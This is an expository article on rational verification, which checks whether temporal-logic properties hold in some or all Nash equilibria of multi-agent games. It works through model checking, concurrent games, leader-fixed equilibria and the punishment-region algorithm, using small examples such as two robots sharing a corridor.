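# Checking whether temporal properties hold in every equilibrium of interacting AI agents

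## Background: agents as players with temporal goals

Rational verification is the problem of working out which properties hold in a system of several interacting agents when each agent acts rationally in pursuit of its own goal. This area of computer science draws on two older fields, formal verification and game theory. It uses temporal logic from formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs against a specification, to state that something always holds or will eventually happen. It uses game theory to model rational behaviour, mainly through the Nash equilibrium, a combination of plans in which no agent can gain by changing only its own plan. The problem is then to check whether a given temporal property holds on some, or on every, course of events that an equilibrium can produce.

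An agent here is any component that chooses actions to pursue its own goal. The survey *Rational verification* (Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2021) lists phone assistants, programs that trade in global markets and the navigation systems of self-driving cars as examples. Such agents usually act on the preferences of different owners, and these preferences may not agree.

### Model checking and temporal logic

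Model checking is the most successful way to verify a program automatically. It begins with a finite transition system, a graph whose nodes are the program's possible states and whose arrows are its possible steps. In *From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking*, Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge (2017) write this graph as K = (S, S₀, R, π). S is the finite set of states, and S₀ is the set of states in which the system may start. R contains the pair (s, s′) whenever the system can step from s to s′, and every state has at least one possible next state. The function π gives the basic statements that are true in each state, such as "the door is open".

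A run is an infinite sequence of states in which each transition belongs to R. The system satisfies a formula if every run from an initial state satisfies it. A single such run that violates the formula shows that the system does not satisfy it, and most practical model checkers return such a run as a counterexample.

Infinite runs are an idealisation, since no machine works forever. In *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, Brice (2026) defends this idealisation with the example of a hydroelectric dam that has to meet every request for power. The number of requests over the dam's lifetime is hard to bound, and an infinite horizon avoids having to choose an arbitrary bound.

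The formulas come from linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for this purpose in 1977. LTL takes the basic statements, joins them with "not", "and" and "or", and adds operators that refer to time. Their exact meaning at time step t of a run is as follows:

- X φ ("next") is true at t if φ is true at t + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at t if ψ is true at some step t′ ≥ t, and φ is true at every step from t up to but not including t′.
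- F φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") is short for ¬F¬φ: at no step from now on does φ fail.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

The standard example of a safety property is G ¬crash, which means that the system never enters a crash state. Any run that violates it does so within finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A typical liveness property is GF delivered, which requires that at every time step a delivery is happening or still to come, or equivalently that there are infinitely many deliveries. No finite stretch of a run can refute this formula, because a delivery could still come later. The formula also puts no limit on the delay between deliveries, so a run in which the gap doubles each time still satisfies it.

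### Concurrent games

A concurrent game extends a transition system, which describes what can happen, with the agents who decide what does happen. In the notation of *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020), it consists of a set N of agents, a set of actions Acᵢ for each agent i, a finite set St of states with an initial state s₀, and a transition function tr. In every round, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, without seeing each other's choices for that round. Then tr maps the current state and the joint action to exactly one next state. Each agent i also has a goal γᵢ, an LTL formula about the run.

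The property φ that a designer wants to check is a separate formula from the agents' goals γᵢ. It matters to an agent only where that agent's own goal happens to involve φ.

A small invented example, the corridor game, has all of these parts. Two delivery robots share a corridor too narrow for both. In each round each robot chooses *go* or *wait*, and the next state records what came of it:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Next state |
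|--|--|--|
| go | wait | d1 (agent 1 delivers) |
| wait | go | d2 (agent 2 delivers) |
| wait | wait | idle (nothing happens) |
| go | go | c (crash) |

The game starts in idle. These rules apply in idle, d1 and d2, but after a crash the system stays in c whatever the robots do. Agent 1's goal is GF d1 and agent 2's goal is GF d2, so each wants to deliver infinitely often and neither cares about the other's deliveries. The designer has in mind a safety property, G ¬c, which holds when the robots never crash, and a cooperation property, GF d1 ∧ GF d2, which holds when both robots keep delivering.

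### Strategies, runs and equilibria

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions over time. In their 2020 paper, Gutierrez and colleagues model it as a finite-state machine with output. The machine has a finite set of internal states, which serve as its memory, and it starts in a designated one. One function assigns an action to each internal state. A second function takes the current internal state and the joint action the agents have just played, and returns the next internal state, so a strategy can react to what others do. In this setting, an agent using a finite-state machine can achieve whatever it could achieve by remembering the entire history.

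A strategy profile contains one strategy for each agent. Because the strategies and the game are deterministic, a profile produces exactly one run. The system and every machine have finitely many states, so some combination of these states must eventually recur, and from then on the run repeats itself. The run is therefore a finite opening followed by a loop, and one can determine the whole run by tracing it by hand until a combination recurs.

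Suppose first that the robots take turns. Agent 1's machine has two internal states, A with output *go* and B with output *wait*. It starts in A and switches after every round, regardless of what has happened. Agent 2 uses the same machine but starts in B. In the first round agent 1 goes and agent 2 waits, so the system moves from idle to d1. Both machines then switch, so agent 2 goes alone and the system moves to d2. The agents keep alternating, so the run is idle followed by the loop d1, d2 repeated forever. It satisfies both agents' goals, the safety property and the cooperation property.

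Now suppose both robots go in every round. Each machine needs only one internal state. The run is idle followed by c forever. Neither robot ever delivers, and both of the designer's properties fail.

Whether these profiles are stable depends on the agents' preferences over runs. The usual choice is crude. An agent prefers every run that satisfies its goal to every run that does not, and is otherwise indifferent. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) expresses this as a payoff of 1 if the goal holds and 0 if it does not. In the corridor game, a crash is bad for a robot only because it ends deliveries, so the robot is indifferent between crashing and waiting forever.

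A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Let σ be the profile, σ′ᵢ another strategy for agent i, and (σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) the profile in which only i has switched. Then σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every σ′ᵢ, the run of σ satisfies i's goal γᵢ whenever the run of (σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) does. Because each goal is either met or missed, an agent whose goal is met cannot gain by switching, so only the agents that miss their goals need checking.

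Taking turns is a Nash equilibrium because both agents' goals hold. The profile in which both always go is also one. Suppose agent 2 keeps its strategy and agent 1 switches to any other. If agent 1 ever goes, it collides with agent 2 in that round. If it never goes, agent 2 delivers in every round and agent 1 in none. Agent 1 cannot reach d1 even once, so it has no profitable change, and by symmetry neither does agent 2. A Nash equilibrium can therefore result in a crash that serves neither agent's goal, because it only requires that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, even if both could gain by changing together.

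A third profile, in which both robots always wait, is not an equilibrium, because either robot could switch to going in every round and deliver forever. But the same idle run can come from an equilibrium. Suppose each robot waits until the other goes, and from then on goes in every round. Both robots still wait forever, but a robot that deviates by going now makes only one delivery before the corridor is permanently taken. It cannot achieve its goal of infinitely many deliveries, so this profile is a Nash equilibrium. Whether a run counts as the result of rational play can depend on what an agent would do in situations that never arise.

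The definition has a softer version for cases in which agents care about degrees. In an ε-equilibrium no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents that learn to act in a random environment. If agent i wants its goal to hold with high probability, its utility uᵢ(σ) is the probability that the goal holds under the profile σ. The condition is then

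uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(σ) + ε for every agent i and every alternative σ′ᵢ.

When ε = 0, an ε-equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose an agent meets its goal with probability 0.90 and could raise this to at most 0.93 by switching strategies. If no other agent could gain more than 0.03, the profile is a 0.03-equilibrium. In the deterministic corridor game, every ε-equilibrium with ε below 1 is also a Nash equilibrium, because any agent that gains by switching goes from 0 to 1. The distinction matters when outcomes involve chance, or when the strategies come from training that only approximates an optimum.

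### Why a third kind of check was wanted

Two established methods can already analyze a system of several agents. Ordinary model checking treats the agents' choices simply as branches in the graph, while the other method plans for a single agent against the worst that all the others could do. Both answer legitimate questions, but a designer of a multi-agent system may need to answer a different one.

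Model checking covers all runs, including those that no self-interested agent would bring about. For example, a robot with a corridor to itself can deliver whenever it likes, but its transition system also contains the run in which it stands idle forever, so a model checker will correctly report that GF delivered does not hold. But if the robot's goal is to deliver infinitely often, that run cannot come from an equilibrium, because the robot would gain by moving. More generally, an agent that can secure its goal whatever the others do will achieve it in every Nash equilibrium. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude in their 2020 paper that whether a property holds on all runs is not the relevant question when some of those runs involve irrational choices.

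Leaving preferences out can also hide behaviour that a designer ought to expect. *Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of eBay, where every auction has a deadline. Bidders therefore hold back their bids until the last possible moment, a practice known as sniping. A graph of all possible bidding sequences includes the sniping runs among many others, but doesn't show that they are to be expected, because it leaves out what bidders stand to gain.

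Wooldridge and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from such cases, that a multi-agent system has no single standard of correctness because each agent has its own specification. This goes somewhat too far, since their own decision problems still test the system against a property φ given from outside, and only the set of runs tested changes.

Planning against an adversary errs in the other direction. In its classical form, LTL synthesis, one player controls some variables and an opponent controls the rest. The problem is to decide whether the player has a strategy that makes a formula true against every strategy of the opponent. This worst-case assumption suits some systems. Brice gives the example of a hospital lift that must eventually reach every requested floor, even if a mischievous child keeps pressing the button for floor 1. The assumption is too strict for a self-driving car, whose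 first priority is that nobody dies and whose second is to arrive. If every other driver might conspire to kill the passenger, the best strategy is to leave the car in the garage.

The corridor game has a parallel to the garage example. Agent 1 can guarantee G ¬c against every behaviour of agent 2, but only by never going, since agent 2 might go in the same round. It cannot guarantee GF d1. Under an adversarial analysis, agent 1 must therefore choose between safety without deliveries and no guarantee of anything. Such an analysis does not account for the possibility that agent 2 would be content to take turns.

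Fisman and colleagues use a file-sharing network to show how much an agent can gain from knowing that the others have goals. Two agents each want to download infinitely often. A download succeeds only if the other agent uploads at the same time, and neither agent has any interest in uploading for its own sake. Against a hostile partner, neither can guarantee even one download. If one agent announces and follows a tit-for-tat rule, uploading in the first step and then doing whatever the other did in the previous step, the partner can download infinitely often only by uploading infinitely often. The partner therefore has a reason to upload, and when it does, the first agent can also download infinitely often. Adalat and colleagues accordingly describe planning for rational agents as typically less conservative than planning for adversaries.

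In a variant of the same network, the weaker assumption that the agents are rational is not enough for a designer to predict which equilibrium will come about. Wooldridge and colleagues analyse this variant, in which an agent must choose between uploading and downloading in each step. They find one equilibrium in which both agents reach their goals and another in which neither does, because both always try to download. Their classification of the game's equilibria omits a third kind, in which one agent always uploads and the other always downloads. The downloader reaches its goal, and the uploader cannot do better by changing its own strategy.

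It is also not always obvious what an equilibrium permits. In their 2020 paper, Gutierrez and colleagues place two robots on a four-by-four grid with obstacles. Each robot has to reach the opposite corner and must move in every step. In one layout, each robot has a pair of free squares it can move between until the other has passed, and an equilibrium exists in which both arrive without a collision. In a second layout, the obstacles are placed so that one robot has no such pair, and no equilibrium brings both to their corners safely. The positions of a few obstacles change the result even on a grid this small, which is a good reason to check with an algorithm.

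### Origins of the field

The problem was first studied as synthesis, in which a computer builds a system from its specification instead of checking a finished one. Synthesis traditionally assumed a hostile environment. In 2009, Fisman and colleagues proposed replacing that environment with rational agents. Their rational synthesis takes one LTL formula for the system and one for each agent, and looks for a strategy for the system together with strategies for the agents that are in equilibrium once the system is in place. They credit Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger with the first game-theoretic treatment of a rational environment in LTL synthesis. That earlier work was restricted to exactly three players, one of them a fair scheduler. Michael Ummels had meanwhile studied equilibria in turn-based infinite games with many players.

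Gutierrez and colleagues (2017) trace the work back to two research communities. Researchers in computer-aided verification had developed alternating-time temporal logic, which can express that a component can guarantee some outcome but cannot directly represent what the components prefer. Researchers in artificial intelligence had tried to specify agents through their beliefs, desires and intentions, but they had difficulty formalising these mental states and turned increasingly to game theory.

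A group at Oxford combined the two lines of work. In its early model, the iterated Boolean game, each agent has a set of true-or-false variables that it can set freely in every round, and an LTL goal about the resulting sequence. In a 2016 paper, Wooldridge and colleagues then set out the general programme, which they called rational verification, as a counterpart to model checking. They also fixed the names of the two central questions. E-Nash is the question of whether a property holds on some equilibrium run, and A-Nash is whether it holds on every one.

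In their 2017 paper, Gutierrez and colleagues objected that agents in iterated Boolean games have more freedom than real programs do, and that other studies take the whole state graph as given, although its size grows exponentially with the number of variables. They instead described each agent in a version of Reactive Modules, a language that working model checkers already used. In this language, an agent is a short list of commands, each with a condition under which the agent may choose it.

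The term "rational verification" has since acquired a second meaning. Brice uses it for the question of whether a given strategy for one agent, the Leader, secures a certain result against all rational responses of the others. In the 2016 paper, the term refers to a question about the equilibria of the whole system, with no strategy given in advance. Brice also considers the question of whether every equilibrium gives a chosen player more than a set payoff. For several standard classes of games, he proves that an algorithm for either this question or the Leader question can decide the other with only polynomial extra work.

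## Holding in some equilibrium, in every equilibrium, or where there is none

Rational verification consists of three yes-or-no questions about a game G and a formula φ. Let NE(G) be the set of Nash equilibria of G, and let π(σ) be the one run that a profile σ produces.

- E-Nash: does π(σ) satisfy φ for some σ in NE(G)?
- A-Nash: does π(σ) satisfy φ for every σ in NE(G)?
- Non-Emptiness: does NE(G) contain any profile at all?

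Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, take E-Nash as the basic problem, because the other two reduce to it. Non-Emptiness is simply E-Nash for the formula "true", which every run satisfies. For A-Nash the reduction goes through negation. A profile's single run satisfies either φ or ¬φ, never both. So φ fails in some equilibrium exactly when ¬φ holds in some equilibrium:

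A-Nash for φ is "yes" if and only if E-Nash for ¬φ is "no".

The algorithm in the 2020 paper by Gutierrez and colleagues uses this equivalence to answer A-Nash. It looks for an equilibrium that satisfies ¬φ. If it finds one, the answer is no, and it returns the agents' strategies as a counterexample. An ordinary model checker returns just a run that violates φ, which would not prove much here, because only the strategies show how the agents would react to a deviation.

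### The corridor game by hand

Taking turns is an equilibrium without a crash, so E-Nash for the safety property G ¬c is "yes".

To test A-Nash for G ¬c, we negate the property and look for an equilibrium that satisfies F c, an eventual crash. The profile in which both robots always go is one, since a robot that waits forever instead of crashing still fails its goal. E-Nash for F c is therefore "yes", and A-Nash for G ¬c is "no". The same two equilibria show that the cooperation property GF d1 ∧ GF d2 also holds in some equilibrium but not in all.

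A-Nash can fail for both φ and ¬φ. In the corridor game, it fails for both G ¬c and its negation, F c, because each is false in some equilibrium.

### When no equilibrium exists

Suppose two agents each set one bit, simultaneously and only once. Agent 1 wants the bits to be equal and agent 2 wants them to be different. We can model this as a concurrent game with a start state and two permanent states, *same* and *diff*, where agent 1's goal is F same and agent 2's is F diff. Whichever bits they choose, the agent that missed its goal would have achieved it by choosing the other bit. Giving the agents memory doesn't change this, because each must choose before it has seen anything. This bit-matching game therefore has no pure equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium in which neither agent randomises.

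A-Nash then accepts every formula, including F same, F diff and even "false", because there is no equilibrium in which any of them could fail. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. The agents will still set their bits somehow, but the check gives no information about which state they will end up in. Ordinary model checking doesn't have this problem, because a transition system always has at least one run to test.

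Gutierrez and colleagues point out the ambiguity in their own procedure. When the search for an equilibrium with ¬φ comes back empty, either all equilibria satisfy φ or there are none. Running the search a second time, on φ itself, separates the cases:

| E-Nash for φ | E-Nash for ¬φ | What follows |
|--|--|--|
| yes | no | φ holds in every equilibrium, and at least one exists |
| yes | yes | φ holds in some equilibria and fails in others |
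| no | yes | φ fails in every equilibrium |
| no | no | no equilibrium exists, and A-Nash accepts both φ and ¬φ |

The corridor game with G ¬c belongs in the second row, and the bit-matching game belongs in the last row for every φ.

Even when a game has equilibria, an answer can be vacuous if the question concerns only some of them. *Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (2023) considers a principal who sees part of what the agents did and asks whether its own goal was achieved, considering only equilibria that fit the observation. In one small example no equilibrium fits, so the goal holds in "every" such equilibrium but not in "some" such equilibrium. A principal who checked only the "every" question would conclude that its goal was achieved, but it has learned only that the agents did not play an equilibrium of the game as modelled.

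The bit-matching game lacks an equilibrium because the agents move simultaneously. If agent 2 could see agent 1's bit first, it would always choose the other one, and agent 1 could not prevent this, so the game would have an equilibrium. Brice relies on the general result that a turn-based game, in which one agent moves at a time, always has an equilibrium if the goals are yes-or-no conditions such as LTL formulas. Vacuous passes are therefore a risk mainly for models with simultaneous moves, including the concurrent games used here.

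An algorithm for Non-Emptiness is enough to answer all three questions. Gutierrez and colleagues state that for any game G and formula φ there is a game H, only linearly larger, that has an equilibrium exactly when some equilibrium of G satisfies φ. One way to build H is to add two agents to G who play the bit-matching game in the first round, without changing the moves available to anyone else. One has the goal "φ, or the bits are equal", and the other has "φ, or the bits are different". If φ holds, both achieve their goals. If φ fails, one of them misses its goal and could achieve it by flipping its bit, whether or not the other agents react to the flip in a way that makes φ true. Therefore, only the equilibria of G that satisfy φ remain equilibria in H.

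### Every run, and what a coalition can force

Equilibrium runs are a subset of all runs, so any property that an ordinary model checker confirms also passes A-Nash. How many more properties pass depends on how many runs the agents' goals rule out, and in the corridor game they rule out none. The threat that made waiting forever stable works for any run that eventually repeats. Both robots follow the run, and if one departs from it, the other goes in every round from then on. A robot that would miss its goal on the run would still miss it after departing, so every such run is an equilibrium run. If an LTL formula fails on some run of a finite system, it also fails on one that eventually repeats, so A-Nash and ordinary model checking give the same answer to every question about this game.

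Gutierrez and colleagues model a data-replication protocol that shows the opposite case. Its replica managers are servers that hold copies of the same data, and each is either serving clients or "gossiping" (exchanging updates). A serving manager may switch to gossiping at any time, and a gossiping manager goes back to serving once another manager is gossiping too. Each manager's goal is to gossip infinitely often, and it can guarantee this alone by switching to gossiping whenever it is serving. Every manager therefore gossips infinitely often in every equilibrium. An ordinary model checker would reject this property because of the run in which all the managers serve forever.

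The two formulas that the paper reports checking on this protocol are less informative. The checks found that no equilibrium keeps all managers gossiping forever, and that in every equilibrium at least one manager is serving infinitely often. Under the rules just described, two managers that gossip at the same time must both return to serving, so both results hold on every run, whether or not the managers act rationally.

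Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is about a different matter, the power of groups of agents. Its central formula is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, gives its meaning: the coalition C has a strategy that enforces ψ whatever the remaining agents do. In the more expressive version ATL\*, ψ can be any LTL formula. Three such formulas describe the corridor game:

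- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G ¬c is true, since agent 1 can prevent a crash by always waiting.
- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ GF d1 is false, since agent 2 can always go.
- ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ (GF d1 ∧ GF d2) is true, since the two can agree to take turns.

The two ends of this scale are ordinary model checking problems. The formula means that ψ holds on every run when the coalition is empty, and that ψ holds on some run when the coalition includes all agents.

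The truth values of these three formulas don't depend on the robots' goals, so they would stay the same if both robots had the goal G ¬c instead. The A-Nash answer for safety, however, would change from "no" to "yes", because each robot could secure its goal by waiting and would therefore achieve it in every equilibrium. With the original goals, agent 1 crashes in some equilibrium even though it has the power to prevent a crash. Conversely, the replica managers all gossip in every equilibrium, although no single manager can make the others do so.

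In Najib's example, two warehouse robots must pick the same loading bay to move a pallet, while other traffic sometimes blocks the aisle. Together they can ensure that both bays are served infinitely often, using a two-state controller that records which bay was served last. The formula treats the pair as a team with one plan, regardless of whether either robot would rather do something else.

ATL\* also has no way to name a strategy profile, as Najib notes, so it cannot express that a particular profile is stable. Strategy Logic, a richer language with variables for strategies, can express this and also that a Nash equilibrium exists.

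### One program given, the others rational

A company that builds one self-driving car knows that car's program but not those of the other drivers. A-Nash treats all agents alike, so it doesn't use this knowledge. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, therefore single out one agent, the Leader, whose program is part of the input. A profile is a Leader-fixed equilibrium if no agent *other than the Leader* can gain by changing its own strategy, though the Leader might. They ask whether every Leader-fixed equilibrium that uses the given program gives the Leader a payoff above a threshold t. For a yes-or-no property, the payoff is 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't, and t can be 0.

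This changes the answer in the corridor game. Suppose agent 1 is the Leader and its program goes in odd rounds and waits in even ones, whatever happens. Agent 2 can then deliver in every even round, so any rational response must achieve agent 2's goal. Doing so requires never going in an odd round, because even one such move would make the goal permanently impossible. Under every rational response, then, no crash occurs and both robots deliver infinitely often. The safety and cooperation properties, which failed A-Nash, therefore both hold against every rational response to this program.

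Other programs do worse. If agent 1 always goes, agent 2 can never deliver, so it has no reason to prefer waiting to crashing, and the safety property fails. If agent 1 always waits, the agents never crash, but agent 1 never delivers.

### The product construction

The fixed-agent question has two graphs as its input, the game and the program. Brice merges them into one larger game and asks about all its equilibria. The program is a finite-state machine, which may leave some choices open, as a protocol does when it gives an agent some discretion. The game is turn-based, so each state belongs to the player who moves there. A state of the product records the game state u and the program's internal state p, and play proceeds as follows:

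1. A new player, called Demon, picks the program's next internal state q from those that the program allows.
2. If u belongs to the Leader, Demon also picks the next game state v from the moves that the program allows. If u belongs to another player, that player picks v as before.
3. Play continues from v and q.

The original players receive the same payoffs as in the original game, and Demon always receives 0. The Leader no longer controls any state, so it cannot deviate, and Demon can deviate but never gains by it. Therefore, only the other players' incentives restrict the equilibria of the product, as in a Leader-fixed equilibrium. Because Demon is indifferent, the equilibria also cover every way of resolving the choices that the program leaves open, including the worst one for the Leader. Brice proves that the program guarantees more than t against all rational responses if and only if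 every equilibrium of the product gives the Leader more than t. With |V| game states and |Q| internal states, the product has |V|·|Q| + |V|·|Q|² states, many of which are usually unreachable.

Brice and colleagues give a small example of a program that leaves some choices open. Player 1 starts in state a and may stay there or move to b. At b, the Leader may stay or move to c, which play can never leave. Both players earn 1 on average if play settles in b, and 0 otherwise. Without a fixed program, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 stays in a forever because the Leader threatens to move to c. The program requires the Leader to stay in b if play has visited a an odd number of times, and leaves the Leader free otherwise. Player 1 can now move to b after a single visit to a and be sure of earning 1, so both players earn 1 in every equilibrium of the product.

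The same idea works for the corridor game, where agent 1's program determines all its moves and Demon has no choices, so only agent 2 makes decisions. Pairing the four corridor states with the program's two internal states gives eight combinations, five of which are reachable. Agent 2 can achieve its goal, so its rational responses are exactly the runs that satisfy GF d2. The question therefore reduces to ordinary model checking of GF d2 → G ¬c.

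Vacuous truth occurs again in this variant, because a program counts as good if it leaves the other players with no rational response, which Brice calls the "temptation of chaos". Finite-state programs can do this in only one of the settings he studies, games with long-run average payoffs that have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. A Leader with unlimited memory can do it in more cases. In one of Brice's examples, another player decides when to leave a state, and the Leader's strategy makes leaving later always more profitable, but never leaving is worse. Any plan that player chooses can therefore be improved, so there is no best response, and the Leader's strategy counts as good for any threshold.

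Brice and colleagues propose instead to test the program against every response that is as rational as possible, meaning every ε-equilibrium for the smallest ε at which any exist. In the bit-matching game, the losing agent can always gain 1 by deviating, so the smallest ε is 1. All four combinations of bits are then 1-equilibria, and F same and F diff no longer pass.

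## How the check is computed

In their 2020 paper, Gutierrez and colleagues search for runs instead of searching directly for equilibria. A direct search cannot work because a strategy may use any finite amount of memory, so a game has infinitely many strategy profiles, and the search would have to compare each one with infinitely many deviations. For a given run, the agents' plans for other situations matter only in whether they can keep an agent that leaves the run from reaching its goal. This depends only on the state the deviation leads to, so an algorithm can compute it in advance for every state.

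Their procedure for E-Nash takes a game and a formula φ and has five steps:

1. Translate each agent's LTL goal into an automaton, and combine the automata with the game.
2. Choose a set W of agents that are to reach their goals, the winners. The remaining agents form the set L of losers.
3. For each loser, compute its punishment region, the states from which the other agents together can stop it from reaching its goal.
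4. Delete the states and joint actions that would let a loser escape punishment.
5. Search what is left for a run on which every winner reaches its goal and φ holds.

The answer is "yes" if the search succeeds for some W and "no" if it fails for every W. For A-Nash, the procedure runs on ¬φ and reverses the answer.

### From formulas to priorities

An LTL goal is a statement about a whole infinite run. A deterministic parity automaton lets an algorithm check it by reading the run one state at a time. The automaton has a finite set of internal states, one of which is the starting state. Its transition function ρ takes the current internal state and the basic statements that are true in the game state just read, and returns the next internal state. Each internal state has a number called its priority. The automaton accepts a run if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

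Three formulas about the corridor game show how this works:

- For GF d1, the automaton enters a state with priority 0 whenever it reads d1, and a state with priority 1 otherwise. Priority 0 recurs forever exactly when agent 1 delivers infinitely often.
- For FG d1 ("from some point on, always d1"), it enters a state with priority 2 on reading d1 and one with priority 1 otherwise. A run with infinitely many interruptions has 1 as its smallest recurring priority, so the automaton rejects it.
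- For G ¬c, it starts in a state with priority 0 and moves permanently to one with priority 1 if it ever reads c.

A nondeterministic automaton could be smaller, but it may have to guess how the run will continue, for example that d1 will never fail again. In a game, the continuation depends on choices the agents have not yet made, so a guess that is right for one continuation can be wrong for another. A deterministic automaton avoids this problem because its internal state depends only on the past.

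The procedure then runs the game and all the automata side by side. A state of this product is a list (s, q₁, …, qₙ) of a game state and one internal state for each agent's automaton. When the agents play the joint action a, the next state of the product is

(tr(s, a), ρ₁(q₁, λ(s)), …, ρₙ(qₙ, λ(s))),

where λ(s) is the set of basic statements true in s. The automata do not restrict what anyone can do, so the agents have the same strategies as before. A profile satisfies agent i's LTL goal in the original game exactly when it satisfies i's parity condition in the product, and so the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

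The product also makes every goal independent of any finite opening of the run, because each goal depends only on which priorities recur forever. LTL goals generally lack this property. For example, a single delivery at the start is enough to satisfy F d1. In the product, the automaton's state records that delivery. Punishment requires this independence because it can begin at any point in a run and has to work regardless of what came before.

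The corridor game needs no separate automata because its states already contain the necessary information. For agent 1, d1 has priority 0 and the other three states have priority 1. For agent 2, d2 has priority 0 and the others have priority 1.

Goals in GR(1), a fragment of LTL, allow a similar shortcut. Such a goal requires that if the conditions ψ₁, …, ψₘ all occur infinitely often, then so do θ₁, …, θₙ. Gutierrez and colleagues (2022) replace the automaton with two counters. The ψ-counter advances when ψ₁ occurs, then when ψ₂ occurs, and so on, and returns to 0 after ψₘ. It returns to 0 infinitely often exactly when all the ψ conditions occur infinitely often. The θ-counter does the same for the θ conditions. The agent reaches its goal if the θ-counter returns to 0 infinitely often or the ψ-counter does not.

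### Computing a punishment region

A state belongs to Punⱼ, the punishment region of agent j, if the other agents have strategies that prevent j from reaching its goal from there, whatever j does. To find these states, the procedure treats the other agents as a single player, the coalition, which only wants j to fail. The coalition members' own goals play no part in this calculation. The coalition and j play a parity game in which they take turns:

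- In state s, the coalition chooses an action for each of its members.
- Agent j learns this choice and picks its own action, and play moves to the next state given by tr.
- Every state has j's priority plus 1. This swaps even and odd, so the coalition wins exactly when j misses its goal.

Agent j moves second in this check, although all agents move simultaneously in the original game, because in a Nash equilibrium j must have no better reply to the others' fixed strategies. These strategies are deterministic, so j can anticipate each of the others' actions when choosing its reply. In the bit-matching game, this means that neither agent can punish the other, which is why that game has no equilibrium.

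When j's goal is to visit a set T of states infinitely often, the computation of Punⱼ starts with X as the set of all states. It replaces X with the set of states from which j can force a visit, after at least one step, to a state in both T and X, and repeats this until X no longer changes. From any state in the final X, j can force infinitely many visits to T. All other states form Punⱼ. For goals with more priorities, Gutierrez and colleagues use Zielonka's algorithm, which applies similar forcing calculations recursively.

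If the coalition can win a parity game from some state, it can win with a memoryless strategy, which chooses actions based only on the current state. A single such strategy works throughout Punⱼ, so the agents have to remember that j deviated but not how.

The region Punⱼ does not depend on the set of winners W, so the procedure can compute it once for each agent and reuse it for all 2ⁿ choices of W.

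### Deletion and search

Once the procedure has chosen a set L of losers, it must find a run in which no loser can gain by deviating alone. The run must stay inside Punⱼ for every loser j, so the procedure deletes all other states. It also deletes some joint actions between the remaining states.

Suppose the plan in state s is the joint action a. Loser j might play a different action a′ⱼ while the others keep to the plan. If this could take the game outside Punⱼ, the plan is unsafe, even if a itself leads to a state inside the region. Gutierrez and colleagues call the pair (s, a) *punishing-secure* for j if

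tr(s, (a₋ⱼ, a′ⱼ)) ∈ Punⱼ for every action a′ⱼ of agent j.

The procedure keeps only the pairs that are punishing-secure for all losers. Winners need no deterrent, since they have nothing to gain by deviating from a run that satisfies their goals.

After the deletions, the game no longer involves strategic choice. The remaining problem is to find one path in a graph that satisfies the formula φ and the parity conditions of all the winners. The automaton for φ enters the product only at this stage, because the designer's property does not affect what the agents want and so cannot affect whom they can punish.

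The procedure rewrites each parity condition as a Streett condition, because several parity conditions on the same graph cannot always be combined into a single parity condition. A Streett condition is a list of pairs (E, C) of sets of states, and a run satisfies it if, for each pair, visiting E infinitely often implies visiting C infinitely often. A parity condition requires that whenever an odd priority occurs infinitely often, a smaller even one does too, which gives one pair for each odd priority. The procedure then combines the Streett conditions by joining their lists.

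The standard method for finding such a path splits the graph into strongly connected components, in which every state can be reached from every other. If a component contains states from E but none from C, a run that stays there cannot keep visiting E without violating the pair. The method deletes those E states and splits the rest again. Eventually it either runs out of components or finds one that contains a cycle and violates no pair. A loop through all the states of that component satisfies every condition. If the initial state can reach the component, the run is a path to it followed by this loop.

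### Why the procedure is correct

The procedure uses a characterisation of equilibrium runs. Suppose a sequence of joint actions a⁰, a¹, a², … eventually repeats and produces the run s₀, s₁, s₂, …. Some Nash equilibrium produces these actions if and only if, for every agent j that misses its goal on the run and every step k, the pair (sₖ, aᵏ) is punishing-secure for j.

Every equilibrium must satisfy the condition. If one did not, some agent j would miss its goal but have an action at some step k that leads to a state s′ outside the punishment region Punⱼ. From s′, no strategies of the other agents can stop j from reaching its goal, so j has a reply that reaches it against the strategies they follow after the deviation. Agent j could then gain by following the original run up to step k, deviating to s′, and playing this reply, which contradicts the assumption that the profile is an equilibrium.

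For the other direction, the proof builds an equilibrium from the run. Each agent's strategy is a finite-state machine that tracks the current state of the game, the current position in the agreed sequence, and a flag that is either blank or contains one agent's name.

- While the flag is blank, the agent plays its part of the agreed joint action.
- If a single loser j departs from the agreed action, all the other agents set their flags to j.
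- From then on, each of them plays its part of the memoryless punishment strategy against j, and the flag never changes again.

If nobody deviates, these strategies produce the agreed run. The agents that reach their goals on it have no reason to deviate. If a loser j deviates, the game moves to a state in Punⱼ, because the pair was punishing-secure. The others start punishing at once, so the rest of the run fails j's parity condition. The rounds before the deviation don't change this, because parity conditions don't depend on any finite beginning of a run. No agent can gain by deviating alone, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. The strategies can respond arbitrarily when two agents deviate at once, since a Nash equilibrium only requires that no single agent can gain by deviating.

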